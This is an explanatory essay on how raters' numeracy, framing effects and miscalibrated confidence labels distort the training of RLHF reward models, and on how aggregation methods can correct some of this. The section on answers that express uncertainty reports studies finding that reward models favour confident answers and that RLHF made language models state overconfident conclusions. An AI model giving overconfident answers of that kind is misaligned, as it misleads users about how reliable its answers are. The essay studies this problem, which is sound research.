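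Zhu and Feldman later repeated the experiments with 860 American workers on Mechanical Turk. FORRT's *Numeracy and Decision Making*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the outcome as mixed. When Zhu and Feldman split participants into more and less numerate groups, they replicated the exam and jelly bean results but not the percent sign result. The effects were also small. Numeracy's influence on the exam framing effect accounted for about 1% of the variation in ratings. For the jelly beans, the association between numeracy and choice was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1 (Cramér's V), compared with the roughly 0.36 that the original percentages imply if the two groups were equally large.

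The direction of the effect can be hard to predict. For *Health numeracy in Japan* (2012), Okamoto, Kyutoku and colleagues asked 300 Japanese adults to rate the risk of surgery on a four-point scale. Each person rated both an operation that 991 in 1,000 people survive and one from which 9 in 1,000 die, with twelve other questions in between. The more numerate group gave both the same average rating. The less numerate group rated the survival wording as riskier by an average of 0.22 points, or about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is the opposite of what the exam experiment would suggest. A developer therefore can't assume that less numerate raters always favor the positive wording, or correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

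People may also see a risk differently and still make the same choice. In *Too Worried to Judge*, Colomé, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Tubau (2018) gave 143 psychology students statistics on breast cancer screening and on salt and high blood pressure. The less numerate students found the information harder to understand and thought breast cancer more likely, but numeracy had no significant effect on how strongly they recommended a mammogram or a low-salt diet. Nearly everyone strongly recommended the mammogram, which left little room for a difference, though opinions on the diet varied more. Two randomized trials in *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries* found that the way numbers were presented made no difference to how well biomedical students and consumers understood summaries of medical research. AI answers are more like those summaries than like a single sentence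 about Mr. Jones, and the surrounding text may weaken the effect of one number.

In a pilot study that Peters describes, undergraduates with lower numeracy more often recommended no treatment for breast cancer, the option with the lowest survival rate. A simpler presentation led more participants to recommend the treatment with the highest survival rate. So presentation can change choices as well as impressions, at least when people need the numbers to see which option is better.

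### Tables and decimals

Raters may also have to judge whether an answer draws the right conclusion from data. Cooper and Vallée-Tourangeau (2020), in *The effects of numeracy and presentation format on judgments of contingency*, asked 127 people whether each of three fertilizers helped a plant to bloom. With each fertilizer, 80% of untreated plants bloomed but only 70% of treated ones, so the correct rating was −1 on a scale from −10 to +10. The hardest problem had many more treated plants than untreated ones, so more treated plants bloomed in total. People who saw a table rated this fertilizer +1.0 on average, while those who saw a bar graph rated it −0.6.

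More numerate people generally gave lower ratings, and the graph helped less numerate people no more than it helped the others. Cooper and Vallée-Tourangeau interpret the lower ratings as more accurate. That interpretation fits the hardest problem in the table format, but in the easiest one the average was already −4.0, so lower ratings there were less accurate.

Many Prolific workers, whom AI developers could plausibly hire as raters, misread similar tables. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel (2024) showed British workers the results of invented studies on whether stricter regulations reduce carbon emissions. In one table, emissions rose in 223 of 298 places with the regulations (75%) and in 107 of 128 places without them (84%), so the regulations seemed to help. In the first experiment, with 556 participants, only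 50% correctly judged a result favorable to the regulations, about what guessing would give, and 58% correctly judged an unfavorable one. In the second experiment, with 1,198 participants, the figures were 44% and 57%.

These workers had passed attention checks and typically spent more than a minute on each table. More numerate workers read the tables correctly more often, but the correlations were modest, from 0.13 to 0.23. If raters had to compare two AI summaries of such a table, many couldn't tell which conclusion was right and would have to choose on some other basis, such as style or their opinion of regulation.

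The number of decimal places can affect whether people believe a figure. In *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable* (Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2011), 3,422 American adults used a mock calculator that put their lifetime risk of kidney cancer at around 2%. Some saw a whole number and others a figure such as 2.1% or 2.133%. Of those who saw the whole number, 52% found it highly believable, compared with 42–45% for the versions with decimals. The effect on average ratings was tiny, explaining about 0.3% of the variation, and it didn't depend on self-rated numeracy.

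Participants then compared their estimate with a second one that had a different number of decimals. 80% found the two equally believable, 11% favored the one with fewer decimals and 9% the one with more. When asked which number was more accurate, 17% chose the one with more decimals and 13% the one with fewer. Raters usually see two answers together, so this comparison is the better guide to their behavior. It suggests that decimals would rarely decide a preference.

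### Errors among highly numerate people

More numerate raters aren't always better judges. In an experiment that Peters describes, people rated the attractiveness of a bet with a 7 in 36 chance of winning $9 and no possible loss. Adding a five-cent loss whenever the player didn't win made the bet worse, but it raised the average rating from 9.4 to 14.9 on a 20-point scale. Peters and colleagues found this effect only among highly numerate people, and Zhu and Feldman's replication supports the result.

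The explanation is that $9 is hard to call good or bad on its own but looks large next to five cents, and numerate people are more likely to make that comparison. A numerate rater might likewise prefer an AI answer that mentions a modest saving and a trivial fee to one that mentions only the saving. No known study has tested this with AI answers.

Highly numerate people can also be more sensitive to framing. Fitz and colleagues asked their American participants to choose between two deals on the national debt limit that would affect 6 million jobs. One had a certain outcome, and the other was a gamble with the same average outcome. When the text described jobs preserved, an estimated 72% of highly numerate people and 63% of the others chose the certain deal. When it described jobs lost, those shares fell to 37% and 44%. The change of wording shifted the highly numerate by 35 percentage points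 and the others by 19.

An earlier experiment suggested, if anything, the opposite. In *Dissecting the risky-choice framing effect*, Peters and Levin (2008) gave 108 students similar choices and found no significant difference in how much the wording affected more and less numerate students, though it tended to affect the less numerate more. The difference was clearer when students rated the certain option alone on a scale from −3 to +3. The less numerate gave it 0.73 with the positive wording and −0.54 with the negative wording, while the more numerate gave it 0.35 and −0.05.

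Differences between the samples may explain part of this conflict. Peters and Levin's "less numerate" students answered between five and nine of eleven numeracy questions correctly, while the average in Fitz and colleagues' whole panel was 6.58. Some of the less numerate people in that panel may have picked a deal at random because they didn't understand the gamble, which would make the group look less sensitive to wording than it is.

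Findings also conflict on whether numerate people are more prone to motivated reasoning, the tendency to reach the conclusion one wants. Hutmacher and colleagues explain that some studies found they are, perhaps because they are better at finding arguments for what they already believe, while others found no difference or the reverse. In their own experiments, supporters of regulation were slightly more inclined to read the tables in its favor (correlations of 0.09 and 0.11), and numeracy didn't significantly change this. The first experiment was inconclusive about whether numeracy affects this bias, but the larger second one gave moderate evidence that it doesn't. But more numerate people were better at recognizing that the two studies had opposite results. A company that selected raters for numeracy might therefore get fewer misread tables but just as much political bias.

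### Answers that express uncertainty

An answer may also contain a number, or a word such as "probably", to show how sure the model is. Raters who prefer a firmer answer aren't necessarily wrong. Collins and Mandel (2019) point out in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* that formal scoring rules also give a forecaster more credit for saying 90% than 60% if the event then happens. But those rules also penalize the 90% forecast more heavily if the event doesn't happen, and a choice between answers has no such penalty.

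Suppose a model answers 70% of a set of questions correctly. For each question, answer A states the model's conclusion flatly, and answer B adds "I'm about 70% sure". Raters who know the facts prefer A when the conclusion is right and B when it is wrong, so A wins 70% of the comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula converts that win rate into a reward gap of 0.85 in favor of A, although B describes the model's knowledge accurately. The hard labels record how often A lost, but not how much harm a confident error could do.

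Suppose raters can check only half the questions and choose the confident answer for the rest. A then wins 85% of the comparisons, for a gap of 1.73. If the model were right only 30% of the time and B gave that figure, A would still win 65%.

Two studies from 2024 found signs of such a preference. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found a bias in human preference datasets against texts that express uncertainty. They also found that language models rarely volunteered uncertainty and that, when asked to state their confidence, models were wrong in an average of 47% of their confident answers. Leng, Huang and colleagues, in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that reward models favored answers with high stated confidence regardless of quality, and that RLHF made language models state more confidence. They reduced the problem by including confidence scores when training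 the reward model.

The results are consistent with raters influencing reward models, which then make language models overconfident, but neither study followed one group of raters through all of these steps. The models are also several generations old, and overconfidence has other possible causes. Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so models score higher by guessing. This would encourage overconfidence even if no human rated the answers.

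People's judgments of an uncertain statement also depend on its wording and on what they know about the outcome. Collins and Mandel had 258 Canadians and Americans read about a financial advisor who called a large rise in a stock either "unlikely" or "about a 20% chance". Participants found the advisor who used the number more credible when the stock rose, and the one who used the word more credible when it fell. Both differences were large (0.96 and 0.80 standard deviations). Credibility did not differ significantly between "likely" and "about a 70% chance". The researchers' explanation is that "unlikely" comes across as advice not to buy, while "a 20% chance" draws attention to the possible gain. All participants learned the outcome before judging, whereas raters often don't know whether an answer is true.

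Neither of the 2024 studies measured the numeracy of the raters who produced the data, and no known study has compared how more and less numerate raters treat confident and uncertain answers. The idea that poor numeracy strengthens the preference for confidence is therefore only a hypothesis. Peters summarizes an experiment with simulated intelligence forecasts that gives it some indirect support. In it, 58 people, mostly graduate students, read accounts of a possible terrorist attack with a stated probability of 1%, 5% or 10%. The less numerate participants' sense of the danger hardly changed with the stated probability and depended more on the story. If raters do the same, a confident tone may influence less numerate raters more than a stated probability of 70% does.

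A less numerate rater might instead overlook the "70%", treat the answer as a firm statement, and penalize it less than others do. Researchers could test this by giving raters of known numeracy otherwise identical answers that say "probably", "about 70% sure" or nothing about confidence. If less numerate raters dislike only the percentage, the difficulty is in understanding the number, but if they also dislike "probably", they may prefer answers that sound certain.

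## What distorted labels do to a reward model

A rater who is 70% sure that answer A is better but writes 84% has still chosen A. Whether the extra 14 points do any harm depends on how the developer uses the label in training.

### From a stated probability to a reward gap

Training adjusts a reward model's scores to minimize a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the labels. Let g be the reward gap between A and B, and let σ(g) be the probability of choosing A that the Bradley-Terry formula gives for this gap. For a hard label in favor of A, the loss is −log σ(g). For a soft label q, developers use cross-entropy, which weights the two possible choices by their stated probabilities:

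loss = −q · log σ(g) − (1 − q) · log σ(−g)

The derivative of this loss with respect to g is σ(g) − q. The loss is therefore lowest where σ(g) equals q, so the best gap is the log-odds of q. A label of 70% gives a gap of 0.85, and a label of 84% gives about 1.7.

Now suppose that all raters overstate their confidence with the same log-odds slope, a. For a calibrated probability p, the fitted gap is then

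g = log-odds(q) = a · log-odds(p)

Every gap is too large by a factor of *a*. A reward model can fit them all by multiplying each score by *a*, which leaves the order of the answers unchanged.

*A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes earlier work by Lee and colleagues that used collected preference probabilities as soft labels in this way. Developers who collect verbal steps can also assign a probability to each step. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 95%, 85%, 75% and 65% for a four-step scale. With these numbers, a rater who ticks the second step instead of the third raises the target gap from 1.10 to 1.73.

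### What a shared slope changes in the trained model

If a developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, only the order of the scores matters, so a shared slope has no effect. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its language models of that name, the company used only this method in its first rounds of training with human feedback.

Meta then added reinforcement learning, where the size of the gaps between scores does matter. Training maximizes the score minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. The best solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Multiplying all scores by a therefore has the same effect as dividing β by a.

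Suppose the starting model writes A and B equally often, β is 0.5, and the calibrated gap is 0.85. The trained model then writes A about 5.4 times as often as B. If the raters' slope is 2, it writes A about 30 times as often, the same ratio that accurate labels would produce with a β of 0.25. The distortion makes the model concentrate on A more than the raters' actual opinions justify.

A factor of two is within the range over which developers set β by hand. Meta used a β of 0.01 for its two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. A developer who tries several values and keeps the best would probably compensate for a shared slope without noticing. Meta also whitened the scores, which normally means rescaling them to a standard average and spread. This removes a shared factor.

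The same equivalence holds for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) expresses the implied reward as a coefficient times the logarithm of how many times likelier an answer has become since training began, so doubling the target gap has the same effect as halving the coefficient.

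A shared slope can still cause trouble if the developer uses a fixed cut-off. Meta's combined reward used the safety score alone whenever that score, converted to a probability, was below 0.15, which corresponds to log-odds of −1.73. An answer with a safety score of −1.0 would be above the cut-off, but a slope of 2 would move it to −2.0, below the cut-off. The developer would have to choose a new cut-off for the stretched scores.

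### When the ranking changes

Rankings can change when raters with different slopes judge different qualities. Suppose raters with a slope of 2 judge accuracy and raters with a slope of 1 judge tone. The developer trains a reward model on each set of labels and adds the two scores. Answer A is better than B on accuracy by 0.6 and worse on tone by 1.0, so its total should be 0.4 lower. But the accuracy labels double A's advantage to 1.2, so A scores 0.2 higher than B.

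The same arithmetic can produce a wrong ranking within a single reward model. Suppose accurate labels would put A above B by 0.6 and C above B by 1.0, and nobody has compared A with C. If the raters who compared A with B have a slope of 2, the model will put A above B by 1.2 and therefore above C by 0.2, although C is better by 0.4. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that preference datasets typically compare each answer only once, so a reward model has to infer most rankings indirectly.

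These illustrative figures assume larger effects of numeracy than have been measured. In both cases, the order reverses only if one group's slope is more than 1.67 times the other's. The Uppsala averages gave rough slopes of 1.4 for the less numerate half and about 1 for the others. At that ratio, A would remain 0.16 behind. The order would reverse only in a closer case, for example if A were worse on tone by 0.8. The work would also have to be divided among raters by numeracy, which is unlikely unless a company assigns, say, medical questions to nurses and poems to any available rater.

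If both kinds of rater label every comparison in equal numbers, the gaps keep their order but stretch unevenly. A calibrated 70% becomes an average label of 77%, equivalent to a slope of 1.4, while a calibrated 90% becomes 94%, equivalent to a slope of 1.3. The gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C therefore no longer equals the gap between A and C, so no set of scores fits all three comparisons exactly.

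### When some raters always answer 50%

Uninformative answers of 50% shrink the gaps instead. Suppose 30% of raters always answer 50% and the rest report the calibrated probability. When the true probability is 90%, the average label is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78%, and the gap falls from 2.20 to 1.27.

| Calibrated probability | Correct gap | Average label | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 57% | 0.28 |
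| 75% | 1.10 | 67.5% | 0.73 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 78% | 1.27 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 84% | 1.68 |

The largest gaps shrink the most, and no gap can exceed 1.73 because the average label never rises above 85%. A reward model trained on such labels would barely distinguish a serious error from a moderate one.

If the 50s are equally common everywhere, the gaps again keep their order. But raters are more likely to write "fifty-fifty" about subjects they don't know. Suppose 30% of them do so when judging medical accuracy and none do when judging style. An answer that is better on accuracy by 2.20 and worse on style by 1.50 should win by 0.70, but the reward model scores it 0.23 below the better-written, less accurate answer.

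This example, too, probably exaggerates the problem. In Kleinjans and van Soest's study, the model classified 22% of responses as focal for the most affected question, and poor numeracy would explain only some of those.

Forcing raters to choose doesn't fully solve the problem. If the uninformed 30% choose at random, half of them pick A. If the other raters are each 90% sure of A and all choose it, A wins 85% of the choices, for a gap of 1.73. But if only 90% of the others choose A, it wins 78%, and hard labels lead to the same gap of 1.27.

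### Margins and weights

Meta used its raters' grades differently in *Llama 2*. Raters marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (or unsure), and Meta subtracted a margin m from the gap for each grade:

loss = −log σ(g − m)

With a margin of 3, a score gap of 3 produces the same loss as a gap of 0 would without a margin. Training therefore pushes the scores further apart for answers that raters consider very different. Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four grades, and also tried a smaller set from 1 down to 0.

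An exaggerated grade adds to the reward gap instead of multiplying it. Suppose 70% of raters choose A, 30% choose B, and all of them give the same grade. Minimizing the average loss gives a gap of 0.85 without a margin, 1.43 with a margin of 1, and 3.29 with a margin of 3. If "slightly better" sets a margin of 1 and "significantly better" a margin of 3, raters who tick the second instead of the first raise the gap from 1.43 to 3.29 without changing their choices.

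The larger margins helped only slightly, raising the reward model's accuracy from 79.1% to 80.7% on comparisons that raters had marked "significantly better" and from 62.5% to 62.9% over all comparisons. The margins also tended to split the scores into a high and a low group, and *Llama 2* warns that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes in the scores' distribution. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that margins alone brought only minor gains on strong preferences, where the differences were already large, but worked well combined with soft labels. Meta removed the margin from its next generation of models because of "diminishing improvements after data scaling", according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

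*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) instead multiplies the loss by the strength of the preference, using 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The paper compares this to showing the model the stronger preferences more often. If every rater gives the same grade, the weight doesn't change the best gap for that comparison. But if raters use the grades differently, those who give stronger grades count for more. Suppose 60% of raters choose B and call it slightly better, while 40% choose A and call it much better. A then receives two thirds of the weighted votes, and the best gap changes from −0.41 to +0.69.

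This result is correct if the minority really does care more. If its members only use strong words more freely, a difference in how raters use the scale has overridden the majority's preference. A single emphatic rater would have less influence in HelpSteer2-Preference than in this example, because Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar ratings of each pair before setting the weight.

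The weighted loss scored 92.7 on RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model prefers the better answer, compared with 91.5 for both the plain loss and the margin loss. Afsharrad and colleagues later repeated the comparison on the same data with smaller models. The weighted loss beat the margin loss with two of the three base models, by 5.1 and 1.3 points, but lost with the third by 4.5 points. So the advantage Wang and colleagues found may depend on the model and training settings.

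### The assumption of unbiased raters

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, set out when a developer can safely treat verbal grades as soft labels. They convert each grade into a number Z between 0 and 1, such as 0.75 for "slightly better". They then make one assumption, which must hold for every prompt x and every pair of answers y₁ and y₂:

E[Z | x, y₁, y₂] = P(y₁ is better than y₂ | x)

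The left side is the average label from raters drawn at random from the population. The right side is the probability that a random member of the population prefers y₁. Individual raters may be far off, but for the assumption to hold, their errors must cancel out on each comparison, whichever scale the developer uses. For example, suppose 80% of people prefer y₁ and the options are "better", "same" and "worse". The assumption holds if 60% of raters say "better" and 40% say "same", because 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

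Liu and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, every scale has the same average loss over the whole population, while finer scales help when data are limited. They call the assumption "wisdom of the crowd", after a competition in which 787 people guessed the weight of a 1,198-pound ox and their average guess was 1,197 pounds. But if less numerate raters all err in the same direction, adding more of them doesn't bring the average closer to the truth.

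Reports of confidence can violate the assumption even if nobody exaggerates. Suppose 70% of raters choose A, 30% choose B, and all of them are 80% sure. The average label for A is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62%, below the 70% who prefer it. The two numbers would match only if everyone claimed to be 100% sure. If the same raters had a slope of 2, they would write 94% and the average would rise to 68%. So exaggeration can bring the average closer to the share who prefer A, and a developer who corrected only the exaggeration would move it further away.

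Raters reported their own confidence, but the developer wanted to know what share of the population would prefer each answer. Liu and colleagues propose telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that answer. This makes the label clear, but it also turns a verbal scale into a percentage scale, which less numerate raters may find harder to use.

In their experiments, finer grades produced more accurate reward models. One condition used the true preference probability as the label, and no one knows that probability for real raters. The experiments therefore don't show whether human raters satisfy the assumption.

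### Learning the cut-points from data

Margins, weights and fixed probabilities all require the developer to decide in advance how much "slightly better" should count. Afsharrad and colleagues instead estimate this from the data with an ordered-category model. The reward gap takes the place of the rater's inner judgment, and they fit the cut-points between categories together with the rewards. If all raters use strong words too freely, the cut-points can move closer to zero while the gaps stay the same. But all raters share one set of cut-points, so the model can't account for differences between emphatic and cautious raters.

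Afsharrad and colleagues tested several methods with three base models, two training datasets and two benchmarks. The version with symmetric cut-points had the best overall score in seven of the twelve combinations. They trained with a single random seed, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

They also corrupted the training labels to test how robust the method is. Moving every label by one step hardly changed the RewardBench score (84.6% compared with 84.3%), and they conclude that the cut-points absorb systematic bias. But the test moved each label up or down at random, whereas a biased rater would move them consistently in one direction. A shift of one step also never turns "A better" into "B better". The result shows that the method tolerates imprecise grades as long as the choices are mostly right, but it is weak evidence of how the method handles raters who consistently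 exaggerate.

Another of their results shows how a change of scale can look like an improvement. When a plain Bradley-Terry model ranked a pair wrongly, the gap between the two scores averaged 3.8, compared with 0.5 for the new method. Afsharrad and colleagues interpret this as less severe errors, but their method includes a penalty that keeps the cut-points, and therefore the rewards, from growing. Dividing all of a model's scores by eight would reduce its average error by the same factor without correcting any rankings. The number of errors also fell, from 433 to 282, and this comparison doesn't depend on the scale.

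### What hard labels keep and what they lose

Hard labels don't change under a distortion that is symmetric around 50% and keeps each answer on the same side of it. A rater with a slope of 0.5, 1 or 2 chooses A whenever the calibrated probability for A is above 50%. Rounding 94% to 100% doesn't change the label either.

Distortions that favor one side do change hard labels. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of cases and the first in 36.5%, and much of the difference came from slight preferences. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or that raters favored what they had read last. If raters were biased towards the second answer by 0.3 in log-odds, a calibrated 55% in favor of the first would become 47.5%, and the hard label would wrongly favor the second.

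A hard label is the same whether the rater is 55% or 95% sure that A is better. If many raters judge the same pair, the share who choose A restores some of this information, but most pairs get only one or a few ratings. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) explains why preference strength matters with the example of an action that usually turns out well but is occasionally catastrophic. To choose between that action and a safe, mediocre alternative, an AI system needs to know how much better the good outcome is and how much worse the catastrophe is, not just the order of preference.

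Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly, so any order-preserving transformation of its scores is harmless. This is true when a developer uses the model to select the best of several answers. The argument is less convincing for reinforcement learning with a penalty, where the size of the gaps between scores determines how far the language model moves.

Most developers still train on hard labels, as Lambert observed. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that using preference strength has not become standard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the Bradley-Terry loss on chosen and rejected answers as the most common objective. Exaggerated grades can therefore affect few of the reward models whose training is public.

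Researchers still use graded labels. In September 2026, Khorasani and colleagues combined margins based on preference strength with a learned scale for each prompt, which makes the loss less sensitive where the labels fit poorly. Their best version won 68% of comparisons against ordinary DPO on one set of 400 prompts, with another reward model as the judge. That version also corrected for answer length, so this result alone doesn't show how much the grades contributed. The learned scale is the same for every rater, so it wouldn't separate careful raters from those who exaggerate.

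### Simulated miscalibration

The most direct comparison of hard and soft labels under human-like distortions comes from de Vries and Thierens (2024), in *Learning with Confidence*. They trained classifiers, not reward models, on 17 public datasets about subjects such as credit, wine and spam. Because they generated the labels themselves, they knew the correct probabilities and could distort them in four ways that psychologists have described. The formula was

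stated probability = p + (b/e) · sin(e · π · p)

where b is the strength of the distortion, up to 0.3, and its sign sets the direction. With e = 1, the stated probabilities are generally too high or too low. With e = 2, they are too extreme or too close to 50%. At full strength, a true probability of 70% changes as follows:

| Distortion | Stated probability |
|---|---|
| Too high (overprediction) | 94% |
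| Too low (underprediction) | 46% |
| Too extreme (overextremity) | 84% |
| Too moderate (underextremity) | 56% |

The third row corresponds to a log-odds slope of about 2. The second turns a choice of A into a choice of B, so it affects hard labels too. De Vries and Thierens also varied the strength at random from label to label. The formula implies that, with this variation, the "too moderate" distortion would push a true 70% below 50% about one time in five, so even this symmetric distortion reversed some hard labels.

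Each experiment ran on 250 random divisions of the data into training and test sets, with four types of classifier. Without distortion, the best method using soft labels significantly outperformed the best methods using hard labels for three of the four types and did about equally well for the fourth. The best soft-label and hard-label methods all used ensembles, which combine the predictions of several classifiers. The soft-label ensembles remained better at ranking cases by their likelihood of belonging to a class under all four kinds of miscalibration and at every strength. Mild miscalibration often improved the hard-label methods, but not enough to match the soft-label ensembles.

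Soft labels had less of an advantage when the correct labels contained little uncertainty. Hard-label ensembles then predicted the probabilities about as well, and they did better when de Vries and Thierens added random noise to those labels. In a separate simulation with noisy soft labels and noise-free hard labels, the soft labels were better up to about 50 examples and the hard labels were better beyond that. Meta similarly found that margins became less useful as the dataset grew.

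These results are encouraging for soft labels, but De Vries and Thierens didn't simulate a mixture of raters with different slopes, which is the case that matters most for numeracy because it could reverse a ranking. All labels in an experiment had the same kind of distortion, as if every rater had the same habit. The derivation above suggests that a shared distortion should do little damage to rankings, which were the main measure.

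They also used real labels from medical experts, who judged whether hospital patients had a urinary infection and rated their confidence from 5 to 10. On 717 of these cases, hard and soft labels predicted the diagnosis about equally well, but soft labels came much closer to the experts' stated confidence. This doesn't show that the experts' confidence was right, and if they were overconfident, a model that reproduced their ratings would be too.

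### Learning strength from each rater's own ranking

Kaufmann and colleagues' method, ResponseRank, uses preference strength without comparing one person's grades with another's. It groups the comparisons, for example by rater, and ranks those in each group from the strongest preference to the weakest. It then trains the reward model so that the reward gaps follow the same order. Each ranking ends with an artificial item with a gap of zero, which ensures that chosen answers score higher than rejected ones.

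Suppose a rater has a clear preference in one comparison and a slight preference in another, and the reward model predicts gaps of s₁ and s₂ in favor of the chosen answers. The probability of the rater's ranking is

exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1) × exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + 1)

For gaps of 1.5 and 0.5, this probability is 0.39. It falls to 0.19 if the model predicts the larger gap for the slight preference instead, so training favors predicting the larger gap for the stronger preference. With only one comparison in a group, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

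Ranking each rater's answers removes the effect of the rater's slope, because slope doesn't change their order. A rater who writes 60%, 80% and 90% for three pairs then provides the same information as one who writes 69%, 94% and 99%. But ranking doesn't help with a rater who uses the scale erratically, because the order is then unreliable. It also discards ties, including any from raters who write 50% to mean "I don't know".

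In simulations where faster responses indicated stronger preferences, ResponseRank matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with 61–83% of the data. Kaufmann and colleagues then tested it on MultiPref, a dataset of AI answers rated by 227 crowdworkers, with four ratings per comparison. Ranking comparisons by how far the four raters agreed raised the score on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, by 3.0 percentage points. Ranking them by each rater's stated strength of preference raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). Ranking by response time did not help, perhaps because raters also had to write justifications.

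The result for stated strength is the most relevant to numeracy. The grades added little even with differences between raters' scales removed, which suggests that uneven scale use was not the main limit on their value in this dataset. This evidence is weak because raters could only call a preference slight or clear, and one label was much more common than the other, so there were few differences to rank. Agreement between raters worked better. It depends only on their choices, so exaggerated confidence can't distort it, but it requires several people to judge every pair.

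## What aggregation can and cannot correct

Paying several people to judge every pair is expensive, and how much it helps depends on whether their errors cancel out. If one rater writes 50% and another 90% for a comparison that deserves 70%, their average is right. If both write 84%, the average is also 84%, and adding a third rater who overestimates in the same way won't improve it.

### Random and shared errors

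For raters who err independently, the expected squared error of their average has two parts:

mean squared error = (shared bias)² + variance / n

If raters scatter independently around their shared average, the expected squared error of their mean rating is bias² + variance/n. The shared bias is how far off the raters are on average, the variance measures how widely they scatter around that average, and n is the number of raters. Suppose raters are on average ten percentage points too high (a bias of 0.10) and scatter with a standard deviation of 0.20. The typical error, the square root of the formula, is 0.22 with one rater, 0.14 with four and 0.10 with a hundred. It can't fall below 0.10, because extra raters shrink only the variance term. The "wisdom of the crowd" assumption in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* amounts to a shared bias of zero.

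Assuming independent errors is also optimistic, because raters who follow the same instructions and see the same confusing statistic may make similar mistakes. If their random errors correlate at 0.2, the average of a hundred raters has a typical error of about 0.135, no better than the average of five independent raters.

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, measured how much averaging helps, using four years of tournament forecasts on geopolitical questions, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership. They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. Among forecasters without training, averaging canceled random errors, which improved the score by about 0.07, but it also increased bias and made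 the forecast less informative, which reversed about 0.02 of that gain. Increasing the crowd from 5 to 75 people brought only a small further gain and did not reduce the average's bias towards 50%.

### Mean, median and average log-odds

Suppose five raters give these probabilities that A is better: 55%, 60%, 70%, 90% and 99%. Their mean is 75%, and their median, the middle value, is 70%. Converting each probability into log-odds, averaging those and converting the result back gives 84%.

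Much of the difference comes from the rater who wrote 99%. If this rater has a log-odds slope of 2, the calibrated probability is 91%.

| Method | As stated | With 91% instead of 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 75% | 73% |
| Median | 70% | 70% |
| Average of log-odds | 84% | 77% |

One person's exaggeration distorts the average of log-odds most when the answer is near 0% or 100%. An answer of 100% would make that average infinite, so Satopää and colleagues replaced 0% and 100% with 1% and 99%.

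The mean has a different weakness in that it can be biased even when raters' errors cancel out in log-odds. Suppose two raters should both say 90%, but one errs upwards by 1.5 in log-odds and writes 98%, while the other errs downwards by the same amount and writes 67%. The average of their log-odds still gives 90%, but their mean is only about 82%, because there is less room for error above 90% than below it. For this reason, Satopää and colleagues recommend averaging probits, a transformation very similar to log-odds. They also eliminated most of the mean's bias by first removing the most extreme estimates, but found no principled way to decide in advance how many to remove.

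None of these methods corrects a slope that all raters share. If everyone's slope is 2, the average log-odds are twice what they should be, and the median rater is as overconfident as the rest.

A developer who trains on every rater's soft labels is in effect averaging them, perhaps without realizing it. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) show in *Who can we trust?* that fitting Bradley-Terry scores to several judges' probabilities gives the same result as averaging the probabilities first.

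### Recalibrating and extremizing

A developer who knows how often past judgments were right can recalibrate new ones. The usual method multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another. The multiplier makes every estimate more or less extreme, and the added number corrects a tendency to favor one side.

Forecasting researchers often find that an average of probability forecasts needs to be moved away from 50%, a correction they call extremizing. Baron and colleagues explain why in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014). First, random errors pull the mean toward 50%, though they don't affect the median and arguably don't affect the average of log-odds. Second, each forecaster knows only part of the available evidence and rightly stays closer to 50% because of what they don't know, which affects all three measures.

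Suppose three raters each check a different claim in two AI answers, and each correctly concludes from that claim alone that A has a 70% chance of being the better answer. If the three pieces of evidence are independent and the raters had no reason to favor either answer beforehand, their log-odds of about 0.85 each add up to about 2.54, which is a 93% chance that A is better. Averaging their probabilities still gives 70%. But if all three checked the same claim, they have only one piece of evidence, and 70% is correct.

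Extremizing, or pushing a combined probability away from 50%, works well on forecasts. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (2014), Satopää, Baron and colleagues tested a formula with one adjustable parameter on the predictions of over 1,300 experts about 69 geopolitical events. The formula outperformed several widely used methods. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that, under its model of how forecasters share information, a small amount of extremizing is more likely to improve an average of probits than to harm it whenever the forecasters differ in how much they know.

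It is harder to say how large the push should be. A skeptical forum post, *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, points out that the extremizing factor is one more number for the analyst to choose. Forecasters can fit it to the outcomes of past events, but most preference comparisons have no such outcome.

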